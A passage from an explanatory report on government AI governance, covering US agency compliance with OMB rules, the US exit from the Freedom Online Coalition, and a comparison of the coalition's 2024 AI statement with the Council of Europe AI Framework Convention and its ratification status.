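Agencies were slow to follow AI rules before Trump returned to office. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main federal AI rules and found that nearly half of agencies hadn't published their required inventories. Most agencies published plans for complying with M-25-21 in September and October 2025, but the plans vary. The Department of Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying risky systems. The small Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, was still working out its procedures.

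The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late. That September, its inspector general reported that the agency hadn't finished an AI strategy, set up a process for identifying high-impact uses, or convened its AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency accepted all six recommendations. It may be doing worse than most agencies, so its record doesn't show how the rest of the government is doing.

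One of the inspector general's examples closely resembles the invented benefits agency. The Small Business Administration hired the software company Palantir for $300,000 to pilot a tool for finding fraud in pandemic loans, and left the pilot out of its inventory. The tool could flag loans as fraudulent. Managers said it wasn't high-impact, but the inspector general thought it was. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraud in government services, so the inspector general seems to have the better case. The managers would be right, though, if a flag isn't a "principal basis" for what happens to the borrower.

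The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, made a similar argument about hiring in August 2026. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), its memo advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. The justification for the decision then comes from the official's own review. The agency wanted to reassure departments it considered "overly cautious".

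Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer guidance but objected that an AI summary or recommendation can heavily influence who gets a job. The European Commission's experiment with recruiters supports this objection. On paper, an official who approves a ranking after a quick glance looks much like one who has studied every application. Testing and monitoring could reveal the difference, but agencies don't have to do either once they've decided that a tool isn't high-impact.

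The federal government also imposes conditions on AI through contracts. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, issued a standard clause for AI purchases that became mandatory on 19 October 2026. Earlier drafts had spelled out the "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that the final version dropped most of that detail but still requires suppliers to provide related documentation and testing methods on request. The clause also protects government data and lets the government check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. The coalition wants buyers to obtain documentation mainly about performance and risk,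 not ideology.

### Leaving the coalition

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, including the FOC. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directs agencies to end US membership, participation and support. It does not mention the AI statement or change any rule on how agencies use AI. M-25-21 stayed in force, and its deadline for high-impact systems came three months later.

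The United States therefore left the coalition and dropped some of its practices in separate decisions. Nine months before the order to leave, OMB removed the duties to notify people and offer an opt-out. The remaining practices still apply because OMB requires them, and FOC membership never made them legally binding. Leaving did end US participation in the coalition's discussions and in drafting any future statements on AI.

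The administration gave no reason specific to the FOC. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) cites wasted money and "globalist agendas" in general terms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the 66 bodies "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful, poorly run", among other criticisms quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump pulls US out of international cyber orgs*. The bodies also include a cotton committee and a climate panel, so these charges can hardly all apply equally to each of them.

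Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* suggests several possible motives for the withdrawal, including hostility to gender equality programmes and a wish to free AI development from human rights safeguards. It acknowledges that this is speculative, and that the US may have left the FOC simply as part of a general retreat from international bodies. The article also notes that the coalition opposes online censorship, which the administration says it opposes too.

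Critics disagreed about how much damage the US exit would do. Ron Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, told CyberScoop that without powerful states such forums "will grind to a halt". Komaitis (2026), in *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom*, expected the coalition to survive but its statements to have less influence. He sits on the coalition's Advisory Network, so he knows it well but also has a stake in it.

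In *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation*, CDT analysts Linzer and Bhatia (2026) stressed what the United States itself would lose. They write that during negotiations on the UN's cybercrime treaty, the coalition gave outside experts a place to press American officials directly for stronger human rights protections. They also argue that American companies benefit when their government helps set international standards. The counterargument is that the United States remains involved in the forums that matter most for setting standards. According to Digital Watch's *US exit from global bodies leaves digital governance mostly intact*, the country still supports the International Telecommunication Union and the main standards bodies.

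The United States formally left the Freedom Online Coalition by a letter of 10 February 2026 to Switzerland, that year's chair. The Coalition said it regretted the decision and remained open to working with the United States again. Media Rights Agenda's *United States Formally Withdraws from Freedom Online Coalition* explains that the Coalition's rules let a member leave at any time just by writing to the chair and the Support Unit.

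Early evidence favours Komaitis over Deibert. On 4 February, the coalition published a statement against internet shutdowns in Iran. By the end of the month, 26 members and one observer had signed it. Every member had endorsed a similar statement on Iran that the United States led in 2022. The American exit can't explain the whole drop, because more than a dozen remaining members hadn't signed either.

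The coalition also kept working on AI. The minutes of its February meeting, *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #2 2026* (2026), report that its AI task force had held a session at the AI Impact Summit in India, where speakers called for human oversight and ways to review AI-driven decisions. Switzerland proposed that governments and the Advisory Network draft a new joint statement before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the other members broadly welcomed the idea.

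## How does it compare with the Council of Europe AI convention, and have governments acted on it?

In the statement, the Freedom Online Coalition acknowledges that some frameworks provide "even more robust safeguards", and names the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024) opened this treaty for signature on 5 September 2024, eighteen days before the statement came out. The treaty's safeguards are mostly stronger, because states that ratify it take on legal duties, must report on their progress and need an independent body to oversee compliance. But the statement gives agencies more practical detail and goes further in a few places, such as human review and opt-outs. The treaty is also not yet in force.

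### Legal force

A state that ratifies the Framework Convention must "adopt or maintain" measures that give effect to it. Apart from one reservation for federal states, it can't opt out of individual provisions, but it can leave the treaty with three to four months' notice.

The word "maintain" gives states a lot of room. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a state may rely on existing laws, and its measures may include guidance, circulars and other non-binding instruments. A government could therefore carry out much of this binding treaty through a document no more binding than the coalition's statement, although it would have to report its measures to the other parties. The drafters also didn't intend to create new human rights. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is good evidence of what the negotiators meant.

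When the United States signed the treaty, the U.S. State Department (2024) presented it as a shared baseline for governments, built on principles the country had long supported. The treaty may still have some influence beyond the formal duties it imposes. The article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the treaty's principles can guide the development of human rights standards.

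### What each text covers

Unlike the statement, the Framework Convention defines an AI system. Its definition, taken from the OECD, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. It leaves out simpler software that only follows rules written by people. The British housing benefit tool, which used no AI, would therefore probably fall outside the convention as well as the statement.

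The treaty applies to public authorities at every level, including town councils, and to companies acting on their behalf, though federal countries such as Canada can limit their obligations on matters that their constitutions leave to provinces or states. The statement refers only to "governments" and their vendors, so it's less clear whether it covers a city such as Amsterdam.

The statement covers companies only as suppliers to governments. Parties to the treaty must also address risks from other private-sector AI, but each can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's main chapters to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine, which has signed but not ratified, chose "other appropriate measures". The treaty's explanatory report allows such measures to be voluntary, so companies in some countries may face little more than a code of conduct.

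Each text also covers some things that the other leaves out. Parties to the treaty must protect democratic institutions, including the independence of judges and fair access to public debate. The coalition's statement lists democracy among the things AI can put at risk, but none of its seven measures mentions it. The statement does cover safety in its own right. The treaty exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights, while the statement has no such exemption.

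### Assessing risks and stopping harmful systems

The treaty's rules on assessment are firmer than the coalition's. The coalition lists what an assessment "may include", while Article 16 of the treaty requires each party's measures to include monitoring and to document the risks, the actual and potential impacts, and how they are managed. The measures must apply throughout a system's life and reflect how severe and likely the harm is. Where appropriate, parties must also require testing before first use and again after significant changes. The coalition's statement has no explicit provision for retesting, which would matter if the hypothetical benefits agency retrained its fraud tool on newer claims.

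The Council of Europe explains how to assess risks and impacts in separate guidance called HUDERIA, which Digital Watch covered in its account of a session on the treaty.

The statement is clearer than the treaty about when governments should stop using an AI system. Under the statement's measures, they should not deploy or keep using a system whose risks are too high. The treaty requires them to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but a government could do that and decide against a ban. The treaty also requires measures that "seek to ensure" that harm is adequately addressed, but doesn't specify that this may mean switching the system off.

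Neither text sets a limit on errors, so the benefits agency's fraud tool wouldn't automatically breach either one.

### Remedies and human review

The benefits agency could avoid the statement's duty to notify people by arguing that an investigator, not the tool, made the decision. This argument is harder to make under the treaty, which requires that people can get enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system and, where relevant, the use of the system itself. An investigator who stops someone's payments largely because of the tool's flag has arguably made a decision "substantially informed by" it. The treaty also requires that people have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities.

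The agency might still avoid the duty to provide information, because each party can decide what "substantially informed" means. The duty also applies only to systems that could significantly affect human rights, and each party decides which systems those are.

The treaty doesn't expressly require a human to review the decision. In *Is there a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention*, Amoroso distinguishes human oversight from the general "oversight" in Article 8, which refers to institutional supervision such as audits and review boards. A June 2022 draft included a human oversight requirement among the procedural safeguards, but the final text omits it. The explanatory report mentions human review only as an example of an effective safeguard, and adds that reviewers should have the "competence, training and authority" for the job.

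The coalition put "timely human consideration" into the remedy measure itself, though it didn't mention the reviewer's authority. It also included an opt-out, which the treaty lacks. The treaty has a rule on a different kind of notice, requiring parties to seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Its explanatory report gives chatbots on government websites as an example.

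### National security

Both texts make an exception for national security without defining the term, but the treaty's exception is narrower. A party doesn't have to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that these activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty doesn't cover national defence.

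The treaty's explanatory report limits the security exception further. The treaty still covers ordinary police work, as well as systems with both security and civilian uses when a government uses them for civilian purposes. It would therefore cover police who use facial recognition to find a burglar, even if a security service used the same cameras. The coalition's text may allow the same reading, but its open-ended exclusion is easier to interpret broadly.

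Each government will probably judge for itself when its security is at stake. If it wrongly invokes security to watch its critics, these AI-specific safeguards might not apply, though its existing human rights obligations still would.

### Data and procurement

The statement is much more detailed than the treaty on data and AI procurement. The treaty has no article on procurement, and its explanatory report mentions the subject only briefly, to clarify that the treaty covers work under public contracts. On data, under Article 12, parties are to promote reliability "as appropriate", and the explanatory report lists data quality and accuracy among the factors that affect reliability.

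The treaty's wording would give little help to an official writing a contract for a fraud-detection tool. The official could use the statement to draw up questions for the supplier about how it collected, prepared and stored the data, whether the data is relevant to the task and covers the range of claims the tool will handle, and what the supplier will do about gaps. The statement is also more specific about training staff to deal with automation bias, while the treaty encourages digital skills in general, including for people who assess AI risks.

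This is partly because the two texts have different purposes. The treaty sets out its principles "at a high level of generality" so that states can apply them flexibly as circumstances change. A state can follow both texts, because Article 22 allows parties to give people more protection than the treaty requires.

### Oversight

The biggest practical difference is oversight. Each party to the treaty must have at least one independent, impartial body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Parties must also report to the treaty's Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations, hold public hearings and help settle disputes.

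The supervision would be fairly mild. Under the treaty, the conference can't fine a government, and a wrongly accused claimant can't bring a case before it. But a government would at least have to describe in writing what it had done, which no endorser of the statement has to do.

### Who has joined the treaty?

None of this oversight has started. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU ratified on 15 May at a ministerial session in Chișinău, according to another Council of Europe (2026) notice.

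The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU doesn't count towards those three because it isn't a member state. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Their first reports would be due by April 2029.

Nine of the 40 states that endorsed the statement have signed the treaty, and none has ratified it in its own name.

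| Position in October 2026 | Endorsing states |
|---|---|
| Signed (9) | Canada, Georgia, Iceland, Japan, Moldova, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
| EU members that have not signed separately (18) | Austria, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden |
| Took part in the negotiations but have not signed (4) | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico |
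| Would need an invitation to join (9) | Cabo Verde, Chile, Ghana, Kenya, Maldives, Mongolia, New Zealand, Republic of Korea, Tunisia |

Once the treaty is in force, the EU's ratification will apply it across the territory of the coalition's 18 EU members in the areas where the EU has competence.

The nine states in the last row, which include all four African endorsers, can't join the treaty yet. The Council of Europe can invite them only after the treaty enters into force, and only if all the parties agree. The treaty's stronger safeguards are therefore of little use to these countries for now, while the statement is already available to them.

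The United States signed the treaty on the first day but has not ratified it, so it has no duty to carry it out. It was still listed as a signatory in October 2026, eight months after it formally left the coalition.

### Reception

The Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, praised the 40 countries for endorsing "foundational principles and practices". It saw the statement as a sign of growing agreement on a risk-based approach to AI. The praise was one paragraph in a press release mainly about a new partnership between the State Department and AI companies.

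SIIA's support is weak evidence that the statement is good. Its members include companies that sell AI to governments and would have to meet the conditions on suppliers, so its support suggests that they didn't find the conditions threatening. That may be because the conditions are reasonable, or because they are voluntary.

Some of the civil society groups that know the joint statement best helped prepare it through the coalition's Advisory Network and its AI task force. They are useful sources on how it came about, but their assessments of it aren't independent.

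### The coalition's 2025 statement

The coalition's next statement on AI, from June 2025, cites the 2024 text only in a footnote, to support the general point that AI can improve public services "when responsibly governed". The members didn't report what they had done about the seven measures. Procurement, the subject of the original American proposal, also appears only in a footnote, as one stage in a system's life. By contrast, the members welcomed the Framework Convention twice in the main text.

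The newer statement repeats some of the same ideas. It calls for risk assessments, human oversight and clear redress procedures in high-risk settings, and adds "independent evaluation". It also goes further than the 2024 text by calling on governments to explore laws with enforceable rights to a remedy.

Fewer states supported it than the 2024 statement, which had 40. At its launch on 25 June 2025, 21 countries had endorsed it, and the list later grew to 24 members plus Taiwan, an observer. Of those 24 members, 22 had also supported the 2024 statement, and the other two are Armenia and Colombia. The 18 states that supported only the 2024 statement include the United States, Japan, Australia, Italy, Spain and Norway, as well as every African and Asia-Pacific state among the 40. Ghana isn't on the list, although the head of its Cyber Security Authority spoke at the launch.

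Some governments may have stayed off the newer text because it covers more ground, including exports of AI systems and the duties of private companies, or because they didn't obtain approval at home. Their absence doesn't necessarily mean they have turned against the 2024 measures. But the number of supporters depends heavily on how support is recorded, since just over half of the 40 governments joined when they had to add their names.

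Germany announced at the launch that it had doubled its funding for the coalition compared with the previous year. The coalition has continued to address AI, and in 2026 Switzerland proposed another joint statement on the subject.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands

The statement's influence is hard to identify in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands because all three had rules before it was published in September 2024. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a scored impact assessment before using an automated decision system, with stricter conditions for higher scores. In 2021, Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for describing algorithmic tools used by public bodies. The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in 2022.

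At the June 2025 launch, the Dutch cyber ambassador, Ernst Noorman, said that the Netherlands had "learned this the hard way" from biased automated systems in welfare administration. He said it had responded by introducing human rights impact assessments, using a UNESCO method to assess its readiness for AI, and setting up the register, which by then held more than a thousand algorithms. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025).

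Noorman didn't credit the 2024 statement in that speech, although his country chaired the coalition when the statement came out and he was introducing the statement's successor. A scandal that ruined families and brought down a government is a much more plausible cause of reform than a voluntary text, though one speech doesn't prove that the statement had no influence. The size of the register is a poor measure of success, since it doesn't show how many algorithms are missing or whether the entries are accurate.

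Noorman also urged governments to use procurement "as a tool also to force companies" to build respect for human rights into their products. The coalition had asked for much the same nine months earlier. He listed it among the next steps, which suggests that governments still had a lot to do.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions gave an MP a narrow answer about AI and benefit claims despite the transparency standard and the statement. Canada's clearest changes since 2024 are diplomatic. It signed the Framework Convention in February 2025 and the coalition's newer AI statement a few months later.

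The statement could matter more in countries that started without an AI policy, the group Denmark had asked about during the drafting. Ghana may be an example. Divine Selase Agbeti, the head of its Cyber Security Authority, told the June 2025 session that his agency was working with the country's data protection commission to explore redress, according to the rough captions in the UN Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025). He didn't link this work to the 2024 statement, but it is the kind of step the remedy measure calls for.

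In the 18 EU countries, any future effect of the joint statement will be hard to separate from that of the AI Act, which is binding. If a French or Polish ministry starts assessing its high-risk systems, the Act will be the more likely reason.
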